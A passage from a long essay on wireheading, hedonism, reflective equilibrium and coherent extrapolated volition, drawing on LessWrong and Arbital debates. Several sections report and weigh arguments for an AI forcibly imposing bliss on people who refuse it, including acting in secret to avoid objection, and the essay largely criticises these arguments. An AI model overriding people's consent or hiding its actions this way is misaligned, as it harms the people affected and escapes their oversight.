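| No | No | No | Torture |

Someone who expects to love wireheading but rejects it is in the same position as someone who has never taken heroin. Muehlhauser's argument from neuroscience contrasted liking with wanting, but this kind of refusal usually expresses disapproval, which is different from both.

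Alexander gave approval the most authority and explained why with imaginary buttons. A dieter who feels an urge to eat the cookie in front of him would not press a button that sent a cookie from the shop straight to his stomach, but he would happily press one that removed the urge. A boy who hopes to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, but not one that removed the ambition. Alexander therefore counted the ambition as something like a real preference and the urge as a mere tendency. He compared bargaining with unconscious urges to bargaining with tornadoes. Robin Hanson had earlier objected to favouring the conscious part of a person over the unconscious part, and wanted a fair compromise between them.

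One reader later gave a good reason not to let approval decide everything. They had concluded after some thought that the approving part of their mind was a prude and that they should have more fun. When they wanted to suppress a pleasure, they said, it was often only because it got in the way of something they approved of more. For example, they did not disapprove of reading funny websites, but they approved more of writing a novel, and they had no objection to the websites after a good bit of writing. Such a person would keep many small pleasures after reflection but give them a lower priority.

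### Reflective equilibrium

People's approval can also be inconsistent. In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* (2011), Alexander imagined asking a man called Bob how long a homeless man should spend in prison for stealing $1,000. Bob says ten years. Much later, having forgotten the question, he says five years for a hedge fund manager who stole $1,000,000. When he is shown both answers, he will probably decide he was prejudiced and change them.

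An equation could predict Bob's original answers from the thief's wealth, Bob's hunger and his team's recent results. Bob would be horrified by it and would accept brain surgery to get rid of it. Alexander preferred to say that Bob has several tendencies, including tendencies towards harshness, fairness and consistency, and that he revises the ones he endorses less until they all fit together.

The method comes from the philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with moral judgements made in suitable circumstances, then looks for general principles that might fit them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, the person can revise either. The result is a reflective equilibrium, and Alexander thought a tendency that has reached one is about as close to a preference as people get.

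Bob ends up with a simpler rule than he started with, but reflection need not always simplify. Alexander discussed a stranger who threatens to do astronomical harm unless he receives $5. If the threat is large enough, multiplying the harm by its tiny probability seems to show that one should pay. Alexander would rather have been inconsistent than pay. A reader suggested that people who refuse are betting that there is a better, consistent rule that nobody has found yet. On either view, someone can keep a firm judgement about a case and reject a simple theory that conflicts with it.

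### Complex drives or complex values?

Wei Dai accepted the godshatter argument's claim that evolution gave people many separate drives. But he argued that if a person's real values are those they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, having many drives does little to show that those values are complex. Much of what looks like value could be mere behaviour that people would discard on reflection.

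The first commenter asked Wei Dai whether he would really discard boredom, sympathy for other people, or the wish not to have an outside agent control his life too closely. Wei Dai answered that he might. On reflection, he disliked a future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing forever because it looked too easy. He could explain that dislike only by his wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, which seemed a poor basis for a value. He added that "discard" was the wrong word, because people have to build their preferences out of their intuitions and so need a reason to include something, not just a reason to leave it out.

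That standard is too strict for almost any value, including pleasure, since hedonists also eventually run out of reasons for valuing it. Wei Dai's questioning shows that a thoughtful person can stop caring about difficulty, but it leads to hedonism only if pleasure is exempt from the standard.

One commenter thought simple values were too improbable to deserve special attention. Few of the values a mind could have are simple, and evolution did not build human brains neatly around one of them. The brain holds an enormous amount of data, and the commenter compared expecting a short summary of it to expecting the air molecules in a room to line up on a grid in one corner.

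Wei Dai replied that not all of this data matters. Some people's brains make them shout curses, as in Tourette's syndrome, or become easily addicted to gambling, but few people would include either tendency in their values. Similarly, a full description of every molecule of air in a room would be immensely long, yet an engineer who wants to heat the room needs only a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. Like the counting argument about long strings of data, the improbability argument justifies some initial doubt, but it can't show how much detail will survive reflection.

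Arbital makes a related comparison with the search for truth. Evolution selected people who could find fruit and recognise poisonous snakes, and their descendants worked out general relativity. They could do so because all factual questions yield to one set of simple principles, such as preferring simpler explanations that fit the evidence. Arbital's page on complex values argues that morality has no such simple core, but acknowledges that nobody can firmly establish this without a well-specified account of what makes values correct, such as reflective equilibrium. Wei Dai had raised much the same point.

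### Values that protect themselves

One commenter replied instead that some values survive reflection because people use them to judge any proposed change to their values. A mother who considers no longer caring about her daughter can see that the girl would then be less safe, and because she still cares, she rejects the change. The commenter thought the desire for varied experiences would survive in the same way.

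Another reader objected that a belief can also make people resist giving it up, and that this is little reason to hold it. A man who believes that all his critics are liars will dismiss every criticism of that belief. But reflective equilibrium depends on what people would endorse after thinking, so a value that reliably survives reflection has passed the test Wei Dai proposed. The objection is stronger against the test itself, because a bad value could also pass. Devotion to pleasure would also lead a committed hedonist to keep valuing it.

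The mother's case is still strong evidence that human values would not turn out to be simple after reflection, at least for most people. She can give up a taste for difficulty without harming anyone, but if she wrongly gave up her love for her daughter, her daughter would suffer. Few parents would dismiss that love as a mere habit just because evolution explains it.

The outcome of reflection may depend on where a person starts. The commenter who had asked about boredom realised that he would begin any change to his own mind by strengthening his safeguards against simpler values, whereas Wei Dai would begin by weakening his, so they could end up with very different values. Wei Dai added that ordinary thinking could have the same effect if two people started with different intuitions. He thought Yudkowsky relied too heavily on humanity's shared psychology to make everyone's values converge.

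A later LessWrong comment pointed out that people were using "reflective equilibrium" in two senses. Philosophers and Alexander usually meant a temporary agreement among a person's judgements, which new arguments can upset. Yudkowsky and others meant the final state a person reaches after considering every argument. No one knows whether such a state exists. A person might reach different conclusions depending on the order of the arguments, or keep changing their mind forever.

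Whether human values turn out to be simple after reflection may depend on the person. Wei Dai thought that people with a strong intuition that morality is simple could well end up with simple values. One reader doubted that the intuition would last, arguing that the usual reasons for preferring simple explanations apply to facts, and that people often mistake something complicated for something simple because they understand it easily. This removes one motive for simplifying, but people may also simplify because, like Wei Dai, they find no good reason to keep the rest of their values.

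### The choices inside hedonism

Perhaps the most damaging reply to supporters of wireheading was that even hedonism is not simple. Before an AI can act on the instruction "maximise pleasure", someone has to decide what counts as pleasure and how to add it up, and different answers lead to very different futures.

| Question | One answer and its result | Another answer and its result |
|---|---|---|
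| What counts as pleasure? | Any reward signal: run vast numbers of tiny learning programs | Only conscious feeling: build minds that can feel |
| Is a reward of 100 ten times as good as a reward of 10? | Yes: store the largest possible numbers | Not necessarily: find another way to measure pleasure |
| Do identical copies count separately? | Yes: copy the happiest mind everywhere | No: run it once, then make different ones |
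| Does the total or the average matter? | Total: create as many happy minds as possible | Average: a few extremely happy minds may be better |

Arbital shows how long the list can become. A programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which first proposes filling the universe with very simple learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. Most people would reject all three. A hedonist could accept the wired brain, but would still need to explain why the learning programs were not good enough. One commenter asked how the moral value of an AI would change if someone gradually removed its memory and intelligence, a question that hedonism alone does not answer.

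Infinite worlds are a worse problem for hedonism. If a world contains infinitely many people, half with 1 unit of pleasure each and half with 1 unit of suffering, the total depends on the order in which we count them. Counting one happy person for each unhappy one keeps bringing the running total back to zero, while counting two happy people for each unhappy one makes it grow forever. A hedonist who thinks the universe may be infinite therefore needs a rule beyond adding up pleasure.

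The commenter argued that slight doubt about each of many such questions makes at least one error likely. If a programmer answers ten independent questions and is 90% sure of each answer, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Some errors would matter little, but a universe filled with programs that feel nothing would have no value to a hedonist.

Wei Dai pointed out that this argument makes all values complex, human or not, so it doesn't show that human values are much more complex than a pleasure maximiser's. The commenter largely agreed, and was more confident that hedonism is underspecified than that godshatter survives reflection. Wei Dai also wondered whether someone with no intuition about one of these questions could be indifferent to the answer. That might work for some choices between the total and the average, but not for the question of what feels pleasure,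 because a person who cares about joy can't be indifferent to whether a universe contains any.

### Should someone write the values down?

Wei Dai argued that the answer affects whether AI designers need a process such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). If the right values are as complex as godshatter, nobody can write them into an AI by hand, so such a process looks necessary. If they may be simple, someone could perhaps discover them within a few decades and program them directly. People who already suspect that some form of utilitarianism is correct might then do better to work out its exact form than to work on CEV.

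Wei Dai's critic answered that many utilitarians had worked on these problems for 60 years and still had no theory precise enough to program. Wei Dai replied that they had little reason to look for one until recently, and that brain science might help to identify pleasure and pain. But research on pleasure in humans and rats isn't enough to determine whether a copied mind counts twice.

The critic also separated the part of CEV that combines many people's wishes from the part that works out what those wishes would become after more thought. A utilitarian may not want to share control of the future with everyone else, but that is no reason to skip the second part. Someone unsure how to count copies should want the AI to work out what they would conclude, even if the AI served nobody else. This greatly weakens the case for writing a theory down by hand.

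LessWrong member cousin_it argued that even an AI that fetches a cheeseburger needs to know a lot about people, or it might kill the neighbour's dog for meat. Wei Dai suggested a simple alternative, penalising the AI for any important effect outside a certain area except the arrival of a cheeseburger. But the programmer would have to define "important", and a definition that covers dogs, fires and frightened neighbours may need much of the knowledge that Wei Dai hoped to leave out. Wei Dai also said that failing to think of a simple goal is weak evidence that none exists, since there are so many to try.

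Even a short description of the right values might be useless. Arbital describes a small program that finds something close to human values by rerunning entire evolutionary histories until a species like humanity appears. It would need an impossible amount of computing power, and would create and destroy a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. So the question on Arbital is whether anyone could reliably find and use a simple specification, as well as whether one exists. Another of Wei Dai's critics had argued similarly in 2011 that if the answer is simple but nobody knows it, people can only give the AI their complicated uncertainty.

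Wei Dai wanted to work out how to answer philosophical questions rather than write down utilitarianism. He thought this plan needed a better defence than the complexity of human drives. He was still pursuing the subject in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a conversation with the researcher Fin Moorhouse that covers, among other topics, whether a good future requires people to agree on philosophy.

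### Agreement and the narrow target

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether people would all aim at the same narrow target, a nearly ideal future. Today a hedonist and a preference utilitarian both want people to be healthy, because health helps with pleasure and most other aims. As technology improves, they run out of shared goals. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, and the preference utilitarian would see little value in it.

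The range of near-ideal futures can be just as narrow under a simple theory of value as under a complex one. For someone who wants the greatest total pleasure, a galaxy of varied, happy human lives may contain only a tiny fraction of the pleasure that the same matter could produce as orgasmium.

More reflection might not make people's values more alike either. Forethought compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two walkers who start at the same place are still close after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. In a purely random walk, taking 10,000 times as many steps typically leaves two walkers 100 times as far apart. Superintelligent AI might let each person simulate millions of years of thought, but people could diverge by choosing different advisers or altering their minds in different ways.

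The comparison assumes that reflection does not strongly push people towards a common answer. Forethought grants that much current disagreement may come from mistakes about facts or logic, which better reasoning could correct. But Wei Dai and his first commenter disagreed about which of their own intuitions to trust, and correcting factual mistakes would not necessarily settle that.

William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments led him to raise the estimate to nearly 10% and then to settle on 5–10%. These figures compare the future with the best possible one, so, as a reply in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, a world could achieve a tiny fraction of the possible value and still be far better than today's.

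Forethought considers compromise between people with different values the most likely way to reach a nearly ideal future. Wei Dai's argument about resources suggests why some compromises could require little sacrifice. In the example with a million units, a hedonist could leave one unit for everyone's ordinary lives and lose almost no pleasure. Compromise is harder if the other side also has a desire that never runs out, such as filling the galaxies with new discoveries, because every unit that goes to one side is then a loss to the other.

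## May an AI give people bliss they say they do not want?

denisbider's proposal of January 2010 left no room for compromise with people who preferred their ordinary lives. As the LessWrong member rwallace understood it, a friendly AI could use force on people who refused bliss, and what they preferred after the change would justify the force.

A hedonist doesn't need to appeal to people's later approval. If pleasure is the only good, bliss is good for people whether or not they ever come to want it. The appeal is meant to reassure people who think wishes matter, by implying that those who refuse bliss are wrong about what they want and will eventually be grateful. Most of the replies attacked this appeal and did not refute hedonism itself.

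### Approval after the operation

In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Sotala admitted that he had used the argument from later approval. He gave it up because people can like something without wanting more of it, as the dopamine experiments also suggest. For example, people who enjoyed a meal may be too full to want more, and people often want to rest after sex. A surgeon could therefore make someone enjoy the electrical current with or without making them want it to continue. Later approval would depend on which operation the surgeon performed, so it is no evidence that the earlier refusal was a mistake.

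One reader objected that people stop wanting food or sex only because of how human bodies work, and that future minds might never tire. Sotala agreed that engineers could remove tiredness, but said they could equally build minds whose pleasure brought no wish for more.

Sotala then imagined the reverse case, in which someone rewires a man to feel excruciating pain and to want to stay in that state. If the pain ever stops, the man compulsively tries to get it back. Sotala called such a person an "anti-wirehead". The man would now say he had been wrong to refuse the operation, but hardly anyone would think his approval made the operation acceptable.

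The table arranges the possible operations by what the person feels and then wants.

| | Wants it to continue | Does not care whether it continues | Wants it to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feels bliss** | The usual picture of a wirehead | Someone who enjoys the current but would not miss it | Someone who enjoys every minute and still wants it to end |
| **Feels agony** | The anti-wirehead | Someone who suffers but makes no effort to end it | An ordinary torture victim |

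If later approval were enough to justify an operation, it would justify both operations in the "wants it to continue" column, including the one that produces agony. A hedonist can easily condemn the anti-wirehead's operation because the man is in pain, but must also accept wiring up a woman who will spend the rest of her life enjoying the current and asking someone to switch it off. Imposed bliss sounds most harmless when the person both enjoys it and wants it to continue, but the surgeon has to create that desire separately from the enjoyment.

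Sotala's argument doesn't fully support his title. He wrote that it makes no sense to say "I thought I wouldn't want this, but I was wrong", because trying the thing has changed the person's brain and therefore their preferences. A commenter replied that wanting something on Tuesday doesn't show that you were wrong on Monday to think you didn't want it, but that you can still be wrong on Monday about what you want on Monday. Sotala answered that he had meant "want" in a narrow sense, and that people can be mistaken about their wants in the everyday sense.

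### Wei Dai's ice cream

Sotala at first attributed the argument from later approval to Wei Dai, who asked for a correction. Wei Dai had been discussing what people would prefer if they knew how wireheading felt, and had never suggested forcing anyone.

He gave the example of someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream they have never tasted, who picks the red one because they like red. An AI then predicts that they would choose the blue one if they knew how both tasted. Wei Dai asked whether the person would really refuse to switch.

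He also listed eight ways a person's wants can change, most of them taken from another commenter. The table gives his verdicts on seven, with invented examples about a woman who refuses wireheading. The eighth was "other", which he also thought would depend on the case.

| Kind of change | Example | Wei Dai's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving a logical uncertainty | She works out what her principles imply | Acceptable |
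| Learning from new evidence | She finds out what the current feels like | Acceptable |
| Correcting a past error in reasoning | She finds a mistake in her case against it | Acceptable |
| Forgetting information | She forgets why she objected | It depends |
| Making a new error in reasoning | She falls for a bad argument in its favour | Unacceptable |
| Unintended physical change | A head injury removes her objection | Unacceptable |
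| Intended physical change | A surgeon removes her objection | It depends |

Telling the woman how wireheading feels would give her evidence, but denisbider's AI would alter her brain. Wei Dai thought the anti-wirehead's change of mind was closer to brain damage than to learning. If an AI asked whether people would choose such an alteration knowing how it felt, the answer would obviously be no.

Sotala said he would switch to the blue ice cream, because he already wanted the one that tasted better. But someone might want the best ice cream available as long as it isn't blue, and the AI's prediction would give them no reason to switch. He thought people who refuse wireheading are often in this position, because they want the best life they can have as long as the enjoyment does not come from a wire.

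Sotala also doubted that evidence would change many minds. People who refuse wireheading usually accept already that it would feel better than anything else. An AI could give them a memory of wireheading, but remembering happiness doesn't make a person as happy as they were. If the memory came with no feelings attached, Sotala expected it to leave their preferences alone, since it would only store a fact they already knew in a new form. If the AI attached a longing to the memory, it would be doing more than informing them.

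With ordinary experiences, people are less careful to separate learning about something from starting to want it. Someone who tastes the blue ice cream does both at once, and nobody calls this tampering. Wei Dai also pointed out that a person can know wireheading is "the best" feeling without knowing how good the best is. Sotala conceded that exact information might persuade a few people.

### Sushi and beef

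One of Sotala's readers described a man who doesn't want to try sushi. A friend persuades, bribes or forces him to, and he likes it so much that he eats it all the time. People would ordinarily say he was mistaken about not wanting sushi. His story has the same outline as one in which someone refuses wireheading, gets it anyway and loves it.

The reader then imagined a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef. He likes it so much that he can't stop eating it, even though this greatly distresses him. Most people would say he was right not to want beef.

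Another commenter pointed out that the man who refuses sushi wrongly expects to dislike it, while people who refuse wireheading correctly expect to enjoy it immensely. The sushi case therefore supports Wei Dai's view that people can refuse things out of ignorance, but it gives denisbider little support, because most people who turned down bliss did not dispute how it would feel.

The vegetarian's case supports Sotala, but it is an imperfect comparison because the vegetarian still disapproves of eating beef, whereas a thorough operation could remove a wirehead's objections along with their other worries. If the beef also made the vegetarian stop caring about animals, his earlier refusal would still have been right if harming animals is wrong, because they would suffer as much as before. Someone who refuses wireheading for the sake of other people can make a similar argument. The argument is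 harder to make for someone who objects only to the kind of life they would lead, since they would no longer mind it after the operation.

### Is consent enough?

rwallace thought that only informed consent given beforehand could make it acceptable to rewire someone's brain, whether the person proposing it was a doctor, a government or a genie. He separated this from the question of what makes a good life. If Wei Dai chose to become a wirehead, rwallace might think he was missing a great deal, but would have no more right to unwire him by force than Wei Dai would have to wire up rwallace.

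The consent rule needs exceptions. When someone asked about people too severely disabled to give informed consent, rwallace answered that one should first repair the disability, if the technology exists, and then apply the rule. But the repair would itself change a brain without consent. The anti-wirehead is a harder case, as Sotala noticed. He can understand the question and will refuse any operation to end his agony, so a strict consent rule would leave him in it.

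One reason for rescuing the anti-wirehead is that he never agreed to the first operation, and the rescue would restore the wishes he had before it. That reason does not justify an AI in altering people whose refusal is their own. If the reason is instead that he is too damaged for his refusal to count, a supporter of imposed bliss can say the same about anyone who turns it down. One commenter nearly did, arguing that an AI would be right to "fix" such a person just as it would be right to fix a depressed patient.

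Consent can also fail when the person gives it freely. Another reader described a woman who wishes she wanted to exercise and alters her preferences so that she does. She makes the new desire too strong and ends up on a treadmill day and night, never wishing to get off, though she may not even enjoy it. She agreed to the alteration but had no idea where it would lead, so an AI that relied on consent would have to make sure people understood the result as well as the procedure.

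### Which changes should an AI imagine?

Sotala saw a problem here for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). An AI that can work out what people would want if they knew more could also work out what they would want after some other alteration to their brains, so someone has to decide which alterations count. Wei Dai's list is a start, because it would let the AI consider what people would want after learning and correcting their mistakes, but not after brain damage.

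One commenter proposed that the AI ask what people would want if they changed in the ways they currently want to change. It could then ask the same question about the changed person. For instance, someone who wants to care more about paperclips might, after that change, want to care more about factories too, and the commenter thought this would be acceptable.

The commenter who compared refusers to depressed patients defended wireheading with the same kind of repetition. People would welcome a small improvement to their minds, and once they had it, they would welcome the next. Eventually they would be just short of total wireheading and could "clearly see" that it was best. On this view, people refuse at the start only because of their preconceptions.

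Suppose there are ten levels of bliss, with wireheading at level 10. People at any level welcome a rise of one level but would refuse a rise of more than three, so a woman at level 1 would refuse level 10. If the AI raises her one level at a time and asks for her approval at each step, she approves all nine steps and reaches level 10. If it asks her at the start how far she is willing to go, she stops at level 4.

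The argument from small steps doesn't show that level 10 is right for her, since a series of small, welcome changes might also turn someone into a person who cares only about paperclips. CEV could lead to level 4 or level 10, depending on whether the AI lets the original woman or her successors decide. One reader said he would never trust his own CEV completely, and distrusted it more with each step away from his present self. He was content with somewhere "nice and tolerable" rather than perfect, which would favour stopping early.

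### Kaufman's holdouts

Two years later, in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Jeff Kaufman imagined wireheading becoming an ordinary part of life. At first it is a kind of retirement for rich people, who save enough to pay others to look after their bodies. As it gets cheaper, people commonly work hard for fifteen years and plug in at 30. A charity that paid for poor people's wires might do more for happiness than the best existing charities. A few people still refuse, and Kaufman asked whether the government should wire them up by force.

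Suppose a holdout has 50 years left to live. Ordinary life gives her 2 units of pleasure a year, and a wire would give her 10. Forcing her to accept it would cause her 20 units of distress and 1,000 other people 0.1 units each. Leaving her alone produces 100 units of pleasure. Forcing her produces 500, minus 20 for her distress and 100 for everyone else's, which makes 380.

To apply preference utilitarianism, suppose her wish to stay unwired has a strength of 60. The operation would give her a new wish to stay wired, with a strength of 200.

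| What counts | Leave her alone | Force the wire on her |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus distress | +100 | +380 |
| Her present wish only | +60 | −60 |
| Her present wish and any new one | +60 | +140 |

A hedonistic utilitarian should force wireheading on a person who refuses it, and so should a preference utilitarian who counts the wish she would then have to stay wireheaded. Only someone who gives priority to what she wants now can easily object.

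With these figures, a hedonist would leave her alone if giving her bliss upset more than 3,800 other people. Frightening the public is a serious harm for a real government to weigh, but a superintelligent AI could avoid it by acting in secret or by giving bliss to everyone who was upset. An AI that cared only about pleasure would have no reason to respect their objections instead.

Kaufman found forced wireheading repellent, even granting that the pleasure was as good as any other. This made him consider preference utilitarianism, but he found cases against it too, such as a small child in front of a fire who insists on having a hot coal. Nobody should give the child the coal, even though the child strongly wants it.

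The child wants the coal without knowing that it will burn. An adviser who considered what the child would want with better information would refuse to hand it over, and would not need to assume that pleasure is the only good. Tomasik was drawn to both theories but thought he might side with a preference utilitarianism based on idealised preferences. That version gives a good answer about the coal, but it protects Kaufman's holdout only if she would still refuse with better information. Wei Dai and Sotala had disagreed about whether such a refusal would last.

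Kaufman's other example was a society where pregnant women drink heavily. The women accept that alcohol harms the fetus but say "the baby doesn't care". Early enough in pregnancy, a fetus has no preferences, so a theory that counts only present preferences gives no reason to protect it. Kaufman thought it plainly wrong to ignore the child's later suffering. He also thought it mattered enormously whether the future contained 10 billion happy people or many times more, although none of them exists or has preferences yet.

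A LessWrong reader answered that the drinking mother will thwart wishes her child will have anyway, such as wishes to learn and to live independently. The holdout will wish to stay wired only if someone wires her up, so refusing to do it leaves nobody's wishes unsatisfied, just as deciding not to have a child does. Kaufman's question about the size of the future population is harder to answer this way, since future people's wishes also depend on whether anyone creates them.

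Death was a further difficulty. Kaufman had thought it bad mainly because it can be painful, causes grief and cuts short a life that might have been happy. If preferences are what matter, death is much worse, because many people want very strongly not to die.

Kaufman leaned towards happiness as the standard of value but was undecided. He saw no good reason to discount pleasure from a wire, but he worried that this view allowed "a very ugly paternalism". He thought value might be more complicated than either theory, or that happiness might be the right standard and his intuitions wrong. He gave little weight to those intuitions, so his disgust at forced wireheading is weaker evidence than it would be from someone who trusted their own.

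Hedonism can also lead to paternalism about choices that have nothing to do with bliss. In *Unhappiness pill, in response to Anders Sandberg*, posted on the forum Felicifia, Arepo (2009) imagined a treatment that lengthens life by 10% but makes each remaining year 15% less happy. A 20-year-old woman who would live to 80 with 10 units of happiness a year has 600 units ahead of her. With the treatment, she lives eight years longer at 8.5 units a year, for a total of 578. Arepo expected that many people would take it anyway, and concluded that hedonistic utilitarians should not pay for its development and might even try to prevent it.

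Another forum member replied that the extra years might let someone benefit from new ways to become happier. The same person suggested erring on the side of people's preferences, since nobody can experience another mind and people should control their own lives. This is a strong practical argument for human governments. It would be weaker for an AI that could measure pleasure accurately, but the claim about control does not depend on uncertainty about how people feel.

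### The Super Happies

Yudkowsky had explored the idea of improvement imposed on others in *Three Worlds Collide*, a science-fiction story he posted in eight parts in early 2009. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children, who die slowly, and consider this their highest moral duty. The Super Happies have abolished pain among themselves and feel the suffering of others as their own. They are far more advanced than humans and intend to change both other species.

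In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide", the alien Super Happies want humans to give up physical pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, though they don't propose wireheading. In return, they would learn humour, make art that humans like and take pleasure in more complex ways, as long as their total pleasure did not fall much. Under the same plan, the Babyeaters, another alien species, would eat their young before the young became conscious. To compensate them, humans and Super Happies would produce extra infants and eat those before they became conscious too.

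denisbider's AI would apparently give refusers nothing except bliss, so the Super Happies are fairer. But the humans still cannot decline. When their captain says that humans have chosen to live with pain, the Super Happies' representative answers that human children have not. A child in pain has no theory about the value of suffering and only wants it to stop.

This is difficult for the crew to answer because they also want to stop the Babyeaters for the sake of the children, so they can't consistently hold that nobody may change a species against its will. They could say that the Babyeaters kill others, while human parents mostly do not cause their children's pain. But parents who could prevent all of that pain and chose not to would still need a reason.

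The captain then argues that the Super Happies must also think pain is sometimes better than its absence, since they suffer when others do and have not removed this capacity. Their representative replies that they have a general ability to share feelings and never expected to meet a species that still suffered. She says that if they ever met one they could not help, they would replace the shared pain with an urge to relieve it. She treats the pain as a side effect, whereas the captain thinks it is part of caring.

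One reader suggested a compromise in which humans would grow up with pain switched off and could choose to switch it on. This answers the argument about children and leaves adults free to decide. Perhaps few would choose pain, in which case suffering would end without anyone forcing an adult to give it up.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the first, humanity accepts the bargain. A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, a LessWrong page that reopened this part for discussion, complained that the Super Happies had removed even harmless options, and that having no acceptable choice drives people to desperate acts. In the second, the crew destroys a human colony's star to cut the Super Happies off, killing 15 billion people. Yudkowsky had said that this would be the "true" ending only if readers thought of the solution themselves.

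Some readers thought that removing suffering would be worse than leaving it in place. One said that life without suffering did not seem bad enough to justify 15 billion deaths, but suspected that the real danger was the side effects. Removing painful emotions would also remove shame and guilt, which might make people more antisocial. The Super Happies would then have to remove aggression, and each repair would require others until little of humanity remained. This is a good reason to let people make such changes slowly and for themselves, but it is a weaker objection to an AI that could foresee every side effect.

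Robin Hanson doubted that the story should change anyone's mind. In a comment that Yudkowsky quoted in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009), he argued that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a skilled writer can sway readers by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. Readers who encounter the Babyeaters first have already agreed to override another species' values before the Super Happies arrive. Starting with the Super Happies might have made them more protective of the Babyeaters. The story can therefore help readers find inconsistencies in their beliefs, but not decide which belief to give up.

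### People left behind

The objections to forced wireheading don't apply to a person who freely chooses it, but that person may leave others behind. A father who consents to his own operation doesn't consent on behalf of the children who would lose him. Kaufman's wireheads pay strangers to look after their bodies, but he didn't discuss who would look after their dependents. One of his readers argued that societies that lost many talented people to wireheading would fall behind those that banned it.

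A friendly AI could do the work that wireheads had abandoned, which would mostly remove the economic objection. There is still a personal objection, because a wirehead's daughter may want her father and not just someone to feed her. Weijers's surveys about the experience machine suggest that such ties matter a great deal. A hedonist could answer that the AI should give the daughter bliss too, so that she would no longer miss him.

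In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson described a pill that raises the same problem. In his example, he is married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would replace these desires with ones that are easier to satisfy, such as watching television and doing mindless work, and he would be more satisfied over his lifetime. John Rawls had complained in 1982 that if only total satisfaction matters, people become "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty when another promises more. A person willing to give up Sam for greater satisfaction does not seem to love Sam very much.

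Unlike an experience machine, the pill would leave Arneson with no false beliefs, so an objection based on contact with reality does not apply. He would know that he had left Sam and would not mind. But he would lose his attachment to one particular person, and a stronger attachment to something else would not replace it.

Derek Parfit gave priority in such cases to what he called global preferences, which concern how one's life goes as a whole. A person can have a global preference against acquiring a new craving, however easy it would be to satisfy. But a thorough wireheading procedure would change global preferences too, so the answer depends on whether the old or the new ones take priority.

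Some philosophers instead hold that we have reason to satisfy the preferences people have, but no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them. This extends Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. In one version, the only preferences that count are those that will exist whatever we decide. This protects the fetus in Kaufman's example, because the child will have wishes whether or not the mother drinks. A forced wirehead's wish to continue does not count in deciding whether to operate, because it would exist only if we operated.

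This gives a clear reason not to impose bliss on people who refuse it. But it gives no reason to create happy people for their own sake, and Kaufman, like denisbider, thought doing so was extremely important. A compromise would count new preferences but let them override existing ones only when the gain was very large. That would protect Arneson's marriage from a slightly better pill, but the gain from a billion years of AI-provided bliss would exceed almost any threshold.
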